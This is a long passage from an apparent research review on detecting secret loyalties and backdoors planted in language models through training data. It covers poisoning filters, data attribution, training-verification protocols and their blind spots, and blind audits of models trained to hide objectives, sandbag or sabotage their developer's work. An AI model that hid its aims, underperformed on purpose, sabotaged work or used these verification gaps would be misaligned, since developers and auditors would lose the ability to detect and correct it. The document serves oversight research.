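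The method relies on poisoned answers resembling each other more than unusual but honest answers do. On translation datasets with 1 to 5 per cent of the examples poisoned, it caught between 96 and 99.8 per cent of the poisoned examples, with a false-alarm rate of 0.0 per cent. An older filter, which looks for words that make a sentence less predictable, caught every example with a simple trigger word but also flagged 77 to 85 per cent of the clean data.

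The planted answers in these tests all contained the same few out-of-place sentences, so they formed tight groups. A loyalty that produces a softer letter one day and a gloomier note on a competitor the next may leave no such group, so we can learn little about the ministry model from these tests. The false-alarm rate of 0.0 per cent is rounded and could be anything below 0.05 per cent. On a million conversations, that would be up to 500 false alarms, twice the number of poisoned conversations in the last row of the table. The rule for picking out the clean group also relies on there being poison to find, so if the method divided the suspicious answers of a clean dataset into two groups, it would label one of them as poisoned.

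Other methods group examples by how training on them would change the model's weights, which could in principle reveal a common purpose behind differently worded answers. *ProtegoFed* (2026) applies this idea when several organisations train a model together without showing each other their data. It identified 92 to 100 per cent of the poisoned examples in four datasets. This could help a developer whose suppliers will not hand over their data, though the planted behaviours were again backdoors. Chen and colleagues tested a related method that caught 34 to 100 per cent of poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 2 to 4 per cent of clean ones.

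### Tracing behaviour back to the data

Training-data attribution starts from something the model did and ranks the training examples by how much they contributed to it. The classic tool is the influence function, which estimates how a behaviour would change if one example counted for slightly more in training. For a behaviour φ and a training example z,

influence of z on φ = −∇φ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z).

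Here L(z) is the model's error on example z, and training on z pushes the weights in the direction −∇L(z), which reduces that error. The gradient ∇φ describes how the behaviour responds to a change in the weights, and the matrix H⁻¹ accounts for the weights moving more easily in some directions than in others. An example has a large positive influence if training on it pushes the weights in a direction that strengthens the behaviour.

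A model has billions of weights, so nobody can compute H⁻¹ exactly, and even approximating it takes a lot of computation. Influence functions also tend to give higher scores to examples that share words with the output. Kowal and colleagues cite work in which plain BM25 matched or beat them at finding the source of a fact. An investigator who traced a soft letter about Corvane might therefore get a list of other letters about mining.

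*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead compares examples using the model's activations. For the suspicious output and every training example, the method records the activation at the end of the prompt, which summarises what the model has read, and how that activation would have to change for the model to begin the given answer. It then ranks the training examples by how closely both records match those of the suspicious output.

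The team tested the new method on three models, each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples of which 250 carried a backdoor. When they started from an output that the backdoor had produced, over 99 per cent of the 250 highest-ranked examples were poisoned. The figure was between 4 and 8 per cent for the older methods, and would have been 5 per cent for examples picked at random. The new method can also highlight the words in an example that mattered most. When the team taught a model the wrong chemical symbol for silver, the method highlighted that symbol in the training answers.

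Attribution requires a bad output to trace, and getting one is most of the problem with a secret loyalty. The method would have suited Grok 4 much better, because users had already published the suspicious answers. xAI could have traced the model's searches for Musk's posts back to its training data. If a batch of examples rewarding deference to the owner had ranked highest, that would have pointed to the data as the cause. A scattering of ordinary text about Musk and xAI would have supported the company's account, in which the model worked out whose views to look up. An investigator without a bad output could write the kind of letter a loyal model might produce and trace that, but these experiments did not test this approach.

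Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, applied attribution to the 378,341 preference pairs used to train the open model OLMo 2. After training on them, the model complied with some harmful requests when the user added a harmless instruction, such as a word limit, and did so on about 7.6 per cent of the test prompts. The researchers subtracted the model's activations for a refusal from those for a harmful answer. They then computed the same kind of difference between the preferred and rejected answers in every pair, and ranked the pairs by how well the two differences matched.

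They then removed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8 per cent of the data, and retrained the model. The rate of harmful answers fell by 63 per cent, to 2.9 per cent, while removing 30,000 random pairs lowered it only to 6.7 per cent. Retraining makes the result convincing because it shows that the examples caused the behaviour and did not merely resemble it, but only someone with the developer's full training set-up can do this check. The ranking cost about 30 dollars, compared with 320 for a method based on gradients and 500 for an AI judge. The AI judge did better when the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs.

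Twenty AI models wrote the answers in this dataset, and Xiao and Aranguri found that some of them wrote a disproportionate share of the most harmful examples. Removing everything the four worst models wrote cut harmful answers by up to 85 per cent, depending on how the researchers chose the four. A developer that records which model or supplier produced each example could search for a poisoned source in the same way, then closely examine that source's examples instead of the whole dataset.

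OLMo 2 learned the harmful behaviour because an automated grader had sometimes preferred answers that complied with harmful requests over refusals, not because anyone had planted it. Attribution can therefore show which data caused a behaviour, but not whether anyone put the data there on purpose.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that harmful examples differ in how much misalignment they cause, and that which ones cause the most depends on the model. Attribution could identify these examples, but a reviewer who read the conversations and deleted the worst-looking ones might leave the most influential in place. A developer who had tested a dataset with one model would also need to check it again before training another model on it.

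### Reading what a dataset teaches

Attribution starts from behaviour, but an investigator might prefer to know what a dataset will teach before anyone trains on it. Bhalla and colleagues built a tool for this from a sparse autoencoder, the technique that breaks a model's activations down into separate features. They applied it to preference data in four steps:

1. Run the autoencoder over every prompt and both of its answers, and record which features are active.
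2. Group features that tend to appear together, so that each group stands for a recognisable concept, such as refusal or religious practice.
3. For each kind of conversation, measure which concepts are more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, and compare this with the rest of the dataset.
4. Rank the largest differences and show a person the conversations behind them.

The output is a list of statements such as "when the prompt is about physics, the preferred answer flatters the user more". A narrow loyalty has the same form. If the preferred answer in conversations with ministry staff were consistently the one kinder to Corvane, that pattern could appear on the list even if each answer looked reasonable on its own.

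The researchers used the tool on Dolci, a public preference dataset, and then trained Llama-3.1-8B on it to test the tool's predictions. The predictions explained 90 per cent of the variation in how much each concept changed across the dataset (R² = 0.9), and 58 per cent for patterns tied to a particular kind of prompt. The tool had found that Dolci rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model did become less safe on standard tests. It also found rarer patterns that the dataset taught, including flattery in answers about physics and a tendency to recognise questions from well-known benchmarks.

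For a narrow loyalty the lower figure is the relevant one, and the true figure might be lower still. The groups of prompts that the tool found often made up only about 0.1 per cent of the data, and the researchers point out that such a small group may not change the model noticeably, which makes it hard to confirm a prediction by training. A group of 250 poisoned conversations in a million would be a quarter of that size. The autoencoder also needs a feature for the principal. One trained on general text probably has features for mining and for praise, but perhaps none for Corvane, so the tool might report that officials receive kinder answers about mining companies in general.

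Xiao and Aranguri also looked for unknown behaviours by comparing a random sample of training pairs with a sample of changes in the model's answers. They found the harmful behaviour this way before tracing it, which is encouraging, but a person had to interpret the groups, and the comparison they show used a few hundred examples. If 250 of a million conversations were poisoned, a random sample of 350 would include at least one of them only about 8 per cent of the time.

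### How much a clean result is worth

Kwon reports in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* that some planted traits have survived even strict screening of the training data's content. A dataset that looks clean is therefore weak evidence that the model trained on it has no secret loyalty.

When a search finds nothing, the strength of the evidence that the dataset is clean depends on how likely the search was to catch poisoning. Suppose an investigator initially puts the chance that a dataset is poisoned at 10 per cent. If the search would catch 95 per cent of poisoned datasets, finding nothing lowers the estimate to about 0.6 per cent. If it would catch only half of them, finding nothing lowers the estimate to 5.3 per cent, and the investigator has learnt little.

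Nobody knows how often a search would catch examples that instil a subtle loyalty, because the tests so far have used backdoors, blatant examples or accidental flaws. A developer could get a rough estimate by having a trusted team plant examples that favour an invented company in a copy of its own data, without telling the searchers. The share of planted examples that the searchers found would be more informative than a success rate from translation data, but it would apply only to the kinds of favouritism that the team had thought of.

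## Checking that the disclosed data is the data used

All of these searches assume that the investigator has the whole dataset. If the developer with 3,000 poisoned conversations out of 100,000 gives the investigator only the other 97,000, every search will correctly find nothing. A clean result is useful only if the investigator also has evidence that the model was trained on this data and no other.

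### Committing to a dataset

A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short string, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A developer that publishes the hash of its dataset before training has committed itself to that dataset without revealing it. If it later hands over a version with some of the data removed, that version's hash won't match the published one.

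Developers can also hash each conversation separately, then hash the hashes in pairs until only one is left. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets a developer prove that one conversation belongs to a committed set of 100,000 by revealing that conversation and about 17 hashes.

A commitment stops the developer from changing the list afterwards, but it does not show that the model was trained on only the listed data. The developer could commit to the 97,000 clean conversations and still train on all 100,000. To rule that out, someone has to check that training on the listed data alone produced the weights.

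### Re-running parts of the training

An early attempt to do this for large language models came from Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. In their protocol, the developer gives a trusted verifier the data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that companies already save at intervals during training. The verifier loads one checkpoint, trains on the data that the developer claims to have used next, and compares the result with the following checkpoint. The comparison uses this measure:

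error = ‖Ŵ − W₁‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖).

W₀ and W₁ are the developer's checkpoints at the start and end of the stretch, and Ŵ is the verifier's own result. The bars stand for the distance between two sets of weights, so the error is the mismatch relative to how far training moved the weights. An error well above what honest repetitions produce means the developer's account of that stretch is wrong.

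A dishonest developer might start from the finished weights and invent a training history that leads to them. To prevent this, the protocol fixes the random choices in training. The developer hashes the full list of examples together with a random number, and a public formula turns the result into the starting weights and the order of the data. Removing one conversation would change the whole order, so a list shortened after training would no longer fit the checkpoints. This does not catch a developer that committed to the short list from the beginning and mixed in the omitted conversations during training.

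### Memorisation tests

Re-running every stretch would cost as much as the original training, so Choi and colleagues looked for a cheaper test to apply throughout. They found that a model briefly predicts the text it has just trained on better than similar text it has not seen. They measured this as

memorisation of an example = average loss on unseen text − loss on the example,

where loss is the model's prediction error. In a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, memorisation of each stretch of data was on average highest at the very next checkpoint. The same pattern appeared in models with up to a billion weights.

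A verifier can therefore sample 1 per cent of the claimed data and check that the peaks fall in the right places. Together with the check on data order, this takes about 1.3 per cent of the computation used in training. The tests detected invented checkpoints and could also detect when the developer had skipped even a small part of the claimed data.

Memorisation tests can't find the 3,000 missing conversations, because a verifier can test only the examples it knows about. The researchers simulated this by adding undeclared data to a single stretch of training, either 50 per cent more text of the same kind or 5 per cent more data in the form of computer code. The memorisation test detected neither. Both additions moved the weights unusually far, which the verifier could see from the checkpoints, and re-running the stretch confirmed the discrepancy. But the researchers warn that a modest amount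 of data in a few stretches would escape these checks, and that the method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. The protocol is therefore weakest against small additions, which matter most for a secret loyalty.

### How many stretches to check

Suppose the verifier divides training into 1,000 stretches and re-runs 50, chosen at random after the developer has committed to every checkpoint. If undeclared data altered one stretch, the chance of catching it is 5 per cent. If it altered ten, the chance of catching at least one is about

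1 − (1 − 0.05)^10 = 40 per cent.

To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of the ten altered stretches, the verifier would have to re-run about 260 stretches, or a quarter of the training. If only one stretch was altered, it would have to re-run 950. These figures also assume that re-running an altered stretch always exposes the change, which may not be true if the addition was small.

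A verifier wastes less effort by starting with the stretches in which the weights moved unusually far than by choosing purely at random. The verifier can often re-run all of the supervised fine-tuning too, because it takes very little compute compared with pretraining. The 100,000 conversations in the example amount to a hundred-thousandth of a pretraining run on 10 trillion tokens. But re-running fine-tuning would not show whether the pretrained model was already loyal.

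### Differences between honest runs

Training a model twice on the same data rarely produces identical weights. Computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds them. That order varies between chips and sometimes between runs. A verifier therefore needs a tolerance loose enough to accept honest developers but tight enough to detect undeclared data.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) sets the tolerance by measuring how much honest training runs vary on ten types of graphics processor (GPU), the chip used for most training. It compares gradients, which indicate how the weights would change next, because some training steps can shrink the evidence of tampering in the weights. In tests that included fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, the system caught every kind of cheating the researchers tried, including manipulation designed to stay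 within the tolerance. Most of the attacks were shortcuts that save computing, such as skipping data, so the result is weaker evidence that the system would catch a few hundred extra conversations that favour Corvane.

False alarms were rare in most settings, but the chance of at least one grows with the number of checks. When the researchers applied a tolerance set on one dataset to another, it wrongly rejected up to 1.1 per cent of honest stretches. At that rate, an honest developer would have a 42 per cent chance of failing at least one of 50 independent checks. At the average rate across settings, 0.055 per cent, the chance would be about 3 per cent.

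*OVIG* covers the case where a company hires another firm to train its model. The company publishes the data and a committee of verifiers checks that the firm used it, so the check would not catch poisoned conversations in the published data. The scheme also relies on firms losing a deposit if caught, which, like the AI Office's fines, would hardly deter someone who stood to gain more.

A developer could instead force its chips to add numbers in the same order every time. Re-runs could then match exactly, so the verifier would not have to allow for small differences. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) reports that fixing the order added 1.6 to 8.2 per cent overhead when training a 7-billion-weight Llama model on eight GPUs.

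### Recording every update

Checkpoints leave long gaps, but saving the weights after every update takes a lot of space. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that each copy of a model with 405 billion weights takes about 810 gigabytes. Saving a copy after each of 100,000 updates would take about 81 petabytes.

The system in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) stores a small fingerprint of the weights instead. For each update, it records fingerprints from before and after, together with a hash of the data used. Each entry also depends on the previous one and is signed, so nobody can quietly insert or remove an entry later. During training, the system replays a random 1 per cent of updates to check that the declared data produced the recorded change. In the paper's tests, it almost always detected undeclared additions in quantities that have been enough for poisoning in other experiments,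 while the 2023 memorisation tests could not do this reliably.

In these tests, however, the undeclared data was spread evenly through the run. A verifier who replays 1 per cent of updates has a 95 per cent chance of catching the tampering if 300 updates were altered, 63 per cent if 100 were, and only 1 per cent if one was. A short fine-tuning run may contain only a few hundred updates, so a verifier should replay far more than 1 per cent of them.

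The system also lets a verifier check whether training included a particular text, even if the developer keeps the rest of the data private. For example, developers with such records could have shown whether they had trained on Pliny's planted text. An investigator could not use this to find unknown conversations that favor Corvane, because the check requires the text itself.

The weak point is the checking software, which runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the developer cannot alter or imitate it. That assumption is reasonable for a public leaderboard of research models, but less so when the suspect is an insider with expert help and control of the machines.

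### Keeping the data confidential

The 2023 protocol requires the developer to give the verifier its data, weights and code, which few companies would accept. Choi and colleagues suggest re-running training on a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a similar system in which devices on the network cables record what passes between the machines, and the verifier re-runs random samples of the recorded work in sealed rooms. The recordings give the verifier evidence that doesn't come from the developer's own logs. Lawfare describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed how the parties to such a check can inspect its code together.

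A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it, could remove the need to show anyone the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that a released model came from a public starting model, a declared training program and a committed dataset. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that cover every update on committed data from proofs that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. The second kind establishes much less, because a model could reach the score after training on any number of undeclared conversations. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which estimates costs for models of up to 13 billion weights, describes a proof of this second kind.

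| Method | Largest model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation and data-order tests (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion weights | 1.3% of training computation, plus any re-runs |
| Re-running random stretches (Su and colleagues) | 4 billion | 14.3% more computation |
| Fingerprinting every update (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Proving each fine-tuning step (VeriLoRA, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report) | 13 billion | About 250 seconds per step |
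| Committing during training, proving samples (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | 405 billion, estimated only | 2–10% of training cost, plus the proofs |

At 250 seconds per step, proving 1,000 steps of fine-tuning would take about three days on one GPU. That would be practical for fine-tuning on the Corvane conversations if the run were small, but far too slow for pretraining. The last row describes a design that nobody has built. Its designers expect a working prototype to take about three years, and it covers only the pretraining of dense models, in which every weight takes part in every calculation. It does not cover reinforcement learning or the mixture-of-experts design that many of the largest models use.

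Zero-knowledge methods could also let an auditor search data without reading it. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a system called ZkAudit has the developer commit to its data and weights and prove that the weights came from training on that data. Auditors can then request the result of any calculation on the committed data, such as the number of conversations that mention Corvane. But they would have to know what to ask, whereas a person reading the conversations might notice something unexpected.

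Secure hardware is the other main option. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that the machine's own operating system cannot read or alter. In a process called attestation, the hardware signs a hash of the software loaded at startup, and an outsider can check the signature against the chip manufacturer's records. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how NVIDIA extends this protection from ordinary processors to GPUs. *PAL\*M* (2026) applies attestation to dataset preparation and training, using a running fingerprint that the system updates with each record it processes.

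Many older machines protect only the CPU, which is too slow to train a large model alone. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a small trusted core on the CPU recomputes random samples of the work that unprotected GPUs do. In either case, the verifier has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the chips. Su and colleagues cite recent research showing that AI workloads on such hardware remain vulnerable to some attacks.

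### Where the data came from

An investigator could not learn from a matching hash who wrote the 3,000 conversations or who approved them. For that, the developer needs a provenance record, which logs what data entered training, where it came from, when it was added and who added it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that nobody can overwrite, approval by several people for each change to a dataset, and a log of every filter or edit. They also want companies to record which model generated each synthetic example, and data suppliers to document who handled a batch before delivery. Storage that nobody can overwrite does not stop someone from entering false information in the first place, so the approvals matter as much as the storage. The approvals would be a stronger check on a single engineer than on a chief executive who can instruct all the approvers.

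These records matter most in reinforcement learning, because the developer cannot hash the model's answers before the model writes them. Choi and colleagues extend their protocol to data that arrives in large batches, but state that it does not apply to reinforcement learning. A developer can still log each conversation as the model produces it. The log should also include the grader and its scores, because a grader biased towards Corvane could teach the loyalty even if nobody had written a poisoned example. In his agenda for Forethought, Davidson suggests extra vetting for data generated midway through training.

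### Replacing the model after the checks

Someone could pass every check on training and then deploy different weights. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly comparing the deployed model's hash with the approved model's, ideally through secure hardware. This is much easier than checking training, because a finished model's weights no longer change.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that would also let outsiders check that an answer came from the audited model. Secure hardware hashes the weights once at startup and includes that hash in a signed statement with each answer. Anyone who knew the audited model's hash could compare the two. The statement also covers the system prompt, because an intruder could put a backdoor's trigger there without changing the weights.

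## The hidden-objective exercise and other blind audits

In a blind audit, one group plants a flaw in a model and another group looks for it without knowing what it is. Researchers use these audits to test whether a team could find a planted aim if it had a developer's training data and weights, and good evidence that the weights came from that data. In the best-known blind audit, which Anthropic ran in 2025, four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. The three teams that had the weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth had only API access, so it could send the model messages and read the replies, and it failed.

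### What Anthropic planted

The model's hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models. A reward model is an AI model that scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning, in place of a human rater. Its scores only approximate what people want, so a model trained on them can learn to exploit their errors.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the original researchers planted the objective in three stages. They first trained the model on synthetic documents about some fifty supposed quirks of reward models, such as scoring any recipe higher if it includes chocolate. They then trained it on answers that exploited these quirks, and finally trained it to hide its objective from anyone who asked.

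The researchers left a few quirks out of the second stage of training. A model that had only picked up habits would not act on a quirk it had merely read about, while a model that aimed at high scores probably would. This makes the exercise more like detecting a secret loyalty than most backdoor tests are, because the auditors had to find a single aim behind many unrelated acts.

### How the teams could find it

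Searching the training data works well once an auditor has noticed something odd. Someone who asked for an onion soup recipe and got one with chocolate in it could search the data for recipes and chocolate, find a document about reward models scoring the combination highly, and then search for "reward model" to find the related documents. An article from the United Nations University describes the auditors tracing misaligned outputs back to particular training data about reward models' biases in this way. They also traced unusual activations that appeared when the model exploited a bias.

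The original study's white-box analysis used a sparse autoencoder that had been trained on the planted documents, so even this tool depended partly on the data. The study also tested two black-box techniques similar to those Lamerton and Roger later tried on their Qwen models. When the model wrote the user's side of a conversation, 1.2 per cent of samples revealed something about reward-model biases, compared with 11.4 per cent when it continued a third-person text about an assistant.

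### What the result establishes

The exercise shows that people can find a hidden objective when they have both the weights and the data. It can't show how much the data contributed, because every team had either both or neither. The comparison between teams with and without this access also rests on one unsuccessful team. If access had made no difference and one of the four teams had failed because it was unlucky or less skilled, the chance that it was the team with only API access would have been one in four.

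The objective was also easier to notice than a narrow loyalty would be. It affected recipes, poems, computer code and health advice, so an auditor could come across a symptom in an ordinary conversation. A model that favours Corvane only with ministry staff would seldom show one. The hidden objective had no principal, since nobody gained from the chocolate. The auditors therefore didn't have to work out whose interests the model served, but they couldn't have started from a list of possible principals.

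A more basic objection is that the successful teams only had to find documents in the training data that described the hidden objective outright, which is much easier than working out a model's objective without them. A real attacker would have no reason to leave such a description in the data.

An investigator can detect a loyalty planted through training data by finding the examples that planted it, without having to work out the aim from the model itself. This is arguably the better method, because the developer's records may show who added the examples, whereas a strange answer from the model shows only that something is wrong.

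This answers the objection that searching the files was cheating, but the exercise still gives little evidence about data that doesn't describe the hidden behavior. The poisoned data in the Qwen study consisted of sample conversations, none of which had to state that the model served politician A. A search for documents about hidden loyalties would probably have found nothing, although a search for the politician's name would have worked.

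### The open replication

In December 2025, Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model from Meta's openly available Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights, and released it publicly with its training data. They tested several audit methods on it but did not repeat the exercise with human teams, so the replication has no success rate to compare with the original three out of four.

Before the concealment training, an AI model that questioned the replica over several turns could get it to describe its objective. Afterwards it almost never could, even when it knew about the quirks or could write the opening words of the replica's reply. The two techniques that had occasionally worked on the original model also failed almost completely. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the concealment had generalised to kinds of questioning the training had not covered. For an outside auditor, this is the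 most discouraging result of the replication, because the small black-box success reported in the original study did not carry over to the replica.

White-box analysis worked better. The researchers ran an existing sparse autoencoder, which had not been trained on the planted documents, and examined the 20 features most active at the start of the model's replies. One feature linked otherwise unrelated behaviors to the planted documents. It was active when the model added a needless decimal place, recommended a film or urged the user to vote, and also when the model read the documents.

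An auditor who didn't know the hidden objective might still have overlooked this feature. In the unmodified Llama, it responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, and sometimes to discussions of machine learning. The researchers already knew the objective when they picked out the feature, and they say they are unsure whether it would have led a team to the objective.

It is also less certain that the replica has a general aim. The researchers used a news article to tell it about a new reward-model preference, then checked whether it acted on that preference more than on one attributed to another source, such as an academic reviewer. The gap between the two grew by 11 percentage points over training in the original model, but in the replica the difference was small and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. The replica does exploit the quirks that its builders held out of training,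 so it learnt more than a list of quirks, but it may be closer to a set of related habits than the original was.

Because the training data is public, other researchers could now run the comparison that the 2025 exercise left out, in which some teams get only the data and others get only the weights.

### Automated auditors

Human teams can take part in such an exercise only once, since afterwards they know the answer, and there are few expert auditors to recruit. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that can start the same investigation afresh as many times as researchers like. The main agent could chat with the model, analyse the training data and use interpretability tools, which show what is happening inside the network. In one example, it used an interpretability tool to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then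 confirmed the guess by testing it.

A single agent solved the 2025 exercise 13 per cent of the time. It tended to fixate on its first hypothesis, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another process combine their findings, which raised the rate to 42 per cent. If ten agents worked independently, at least one would succeed about 75 per cent of the time. The combined system's lower rate suggests that either the agents made the same mistakes or a correct answer was hard to recognise among the wrong ones. An investigator who ran many audits of a model suspected of a secret loyalty would also face the problem of recognising a correct answer.

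According to Anthropic, meaning-based search of the training data and interpretability tools were both key to winning. The 13 and 42 per cent success rates are for an agent with the whole toolkit, so neither measures how much access to the data helped. Agents that could search the planted documents still failed most of the time, which weakens the objection that those documents made the exercise trivial. The researchers also warn that they used the 2025 exercise both to develop and to test the agents, so the rates could be lower on a model not used in their development. The agents sometimes lost track of long investigations in ways a person would not, which makes them an imperfect guide to what human auditors could do.

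Two other agents in the same project are relevant to loyalties. One holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel to provoke bad behaviour. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many transcripts it produced. The other takes a description of a suspected behaviour and builds a test for it. In 88 per cent of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. That could save much work for an auditor who already suspected the model of favouring Corvane when talking to ministry staff. But the failures were mostly on subtle or rare behaviours, and a narrow loyalty is also subtle and rarely shows.

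### The sandbagging exercise

The 2025 teams knew that their model was flawed, so the exercise could not show whether they would have wrongly flagged a sound one. Taylor and Bloom, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging [paper]*, commenting on a later exercise by the UK AI Security Institute and two partners, point out that the 2025 auditors had to choose the right hypothesis from many, while the later auditors had one hypothesis, fixed in advance, and had to decide which models it was true of. An auditor who goes through a list of possible principals, checking whether the model favours each one, has the second kind of task.

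Sandbagging means hiding ability during a test, for example so that a model with dangerous skills appears safe to release. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had a team of three or four auditors examine five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. The other three did not, though their builders had given two of them odd but harmless habits. For comparison, the auditors also had a small model that they knew did not sandbag. They spent 160 person-hours on the first phase, reading transcripts, trying different prompts and probing activations. In a second phase of 80 person-hours, they could also train the models.

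The table gives the auditors' overall estimate of the chance that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | First phase | With training allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Innocent; overused double negatives and repeated multiple-choice options | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent; sometimes switched language while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent; the small comparison model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |
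| Cedar | Sandbagged on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on computer-security tasks; shared Baobab's habits | 93% | 49% |

In the first phase the auditors classified only Oak correctly. They wrote that Cedar was "the only model that should be deployed". In the second phase they classified two of the five correctly, Cedar and Maple. The second score depends on the classification threshold, because the auditors gave Maple and Oak the same 49 per cent, which counted as correct only for Maple.

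The auditors fine-tuned every model except Yew, which they had no time to train. They trained each one on a single correct worked answer from a test and measured how much its score on that test improved. This exposed Cedar, whose scores rose sharply on several tests. Fine-tuning on the security tasks would also have exposed Oak by raising its score about 35 percentage points, but the auditors ran out of time to try it. Oak's sandbagging was too narrow to show up on the other tests they used.

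This training removed the sandbagging every time, but it did not reliably identify the sandbaggers. Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest that developers train models in this way before testing them, without waiting for proof of sandbagging. Removing a loyalty this way would be harder, because a letter about a mining licence, unlike a science question, usually has no correct answer to train on. Removing the behaviour would also not show who had planted it.

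### How the auditors came to suspect innocent models

Yew is the clearest case, since it was the comparison model with inactive layers added to make it look bigger. The auditors expected a larger model to be more capable, so when Yew repeated commands that had already failed, they thought it was feigning incompetence. They had considered the same model innocent when they watched it under its own name.

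Other evidence was misleading in a similar way. An AI agent that read Baobab's transcripts took its accuracy of 49.9 per cent as a sign of deliberate calibration, because a score so close to half would look neither weak nor strong. The agent would presumably have found a reason to suspect 30 or 70 per cent too. The auditors also tried a range of system prompts, including Bible verses, expecting that an innocent model would gain little from them, but several innocent models improved more than Cedar did. Different models responded to different prompts, so the comparison model was not a useful baseline.

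Linear probes for deception pointed to Cedar across many tests, and relying on them would have improved the auditors' first-phase predictions. But the probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the auditors did not trust them enough to overrule their other evidence. The probes made Maple look suspicious too, but this effect disappeared when the researchers later compared its scores with a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations.

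Two features of the exercise probably exaggerated the suspicion. To win, the auditors had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90 per cent or more for sandbaggers and 50 per cent or less for innocent models, and the researchers think this encouraged the auditors to overstate their confidence. The builders also gave the innocent models habits meant to mislead the auditors. In an earlier trial with simpler models, the auditors caught one of two sandbaggers, moderately suspected the other and accused none of the three innocent models. A commercial model would not usually have habits designed to confuse an auditor, but it would have plenty of accidental ones.

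In the first phase, the auditors caught Oak but missed the other guilty model and flagged all three innocent ones, so a flag alone was not evidence of guilt. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that the most promising methods, training and probes, need deeper access than outside evaluators often get.

Sandbagging models may also be unusually hard to tell from innocent ones. Taylor and Bloom note that an innocent model can underperform until someone finds the right prompt, so telling the two apart depends partly on knowing why the model underperforms. The cause of favouritism can be similarly hard to establish, as it was with Grok 4.

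### An audit with no false accusations

Auditors did much better in a later exercise at Anthropic. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two that were not trained to do so. Petri, the tool that Lamerton and Roger also used, produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher then had two hours to judge the models and got all five right, a result that random guessing would produce about 3 per cent of the time. He put the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for the three saboteurs and below 50 per cent for the other two.

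The saboteurs were somewhat like secretly loyal models, except that they acted against one organisation, misbehaving mainly when they worked for Anthropic. They were not trained to conceal this. They sometimes sabotaged coding work unrelated to Anthropic, and in some transcripts they plainly stated their intention. This made them easier to audit than a model trained to hide its aim, as the 2025 model was.

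Petri's summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three. Petri had usually marked the incriminating transcripts for the other two correctly, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid them. The auditor found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The innocent models complicated the audit because they misbehaved more than Anthropic's commercial Claude models, and one gave a clearly misleading report when asked to act as a monitor. The auditor treated this as a reason for follow-up and did not call the model a saboteur, which is probably the main difference from how the sandbagging auditors treated Yew.

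Treutlein and colleagues note that average scores alone would have been enough if the innocent models had been as well behaved as the commercial ones. An audit's apparent success thus depends heavily on the models chosen for comparison. The untrained 1.5B Qwen model is another example, since it looked loyal because it would help almost anyone do harm.

### How many innocent models an audit has to clear

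Neither exercise measured a false-accusation rate precisely. At the 95 per cent confidence level, a method that clears two out of two innocent models could still have a false-accusation rate as high as 78 per cent, and one that accuses three out of three could have a rate as low as 37 per cent. To show that its rate is below 5 per cent, a method would have to clear about 59 innocent models in a row. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that ten test models and one team of auditors cannot support statistical guarantees.

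Automated auditors make a test of that size feasible. The models without planted loyalties should include some that still have strong opinions about companies and politicians, because a test without them would make the auditors look more accurate than they are.

A false accusation of secret loyalty would also do more harm than one of sandbagging. A developer can respond to suspected sandbagging with more training and lose little if the suspicion was wrong. Accusing a model of secret loyalty means naming a beneficiary and implying that somebody committed a serious offence on the beneficiary's behalf, perhaps an employee who only handled the data. Corvane might have done nothing. An auditor who finds favouritism in a model's answers would do better to report it first, with the comparison cases, and to search the training data for its source before anyone names a culprit.

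## AuditBench and comparisons with the model before fine-tuning

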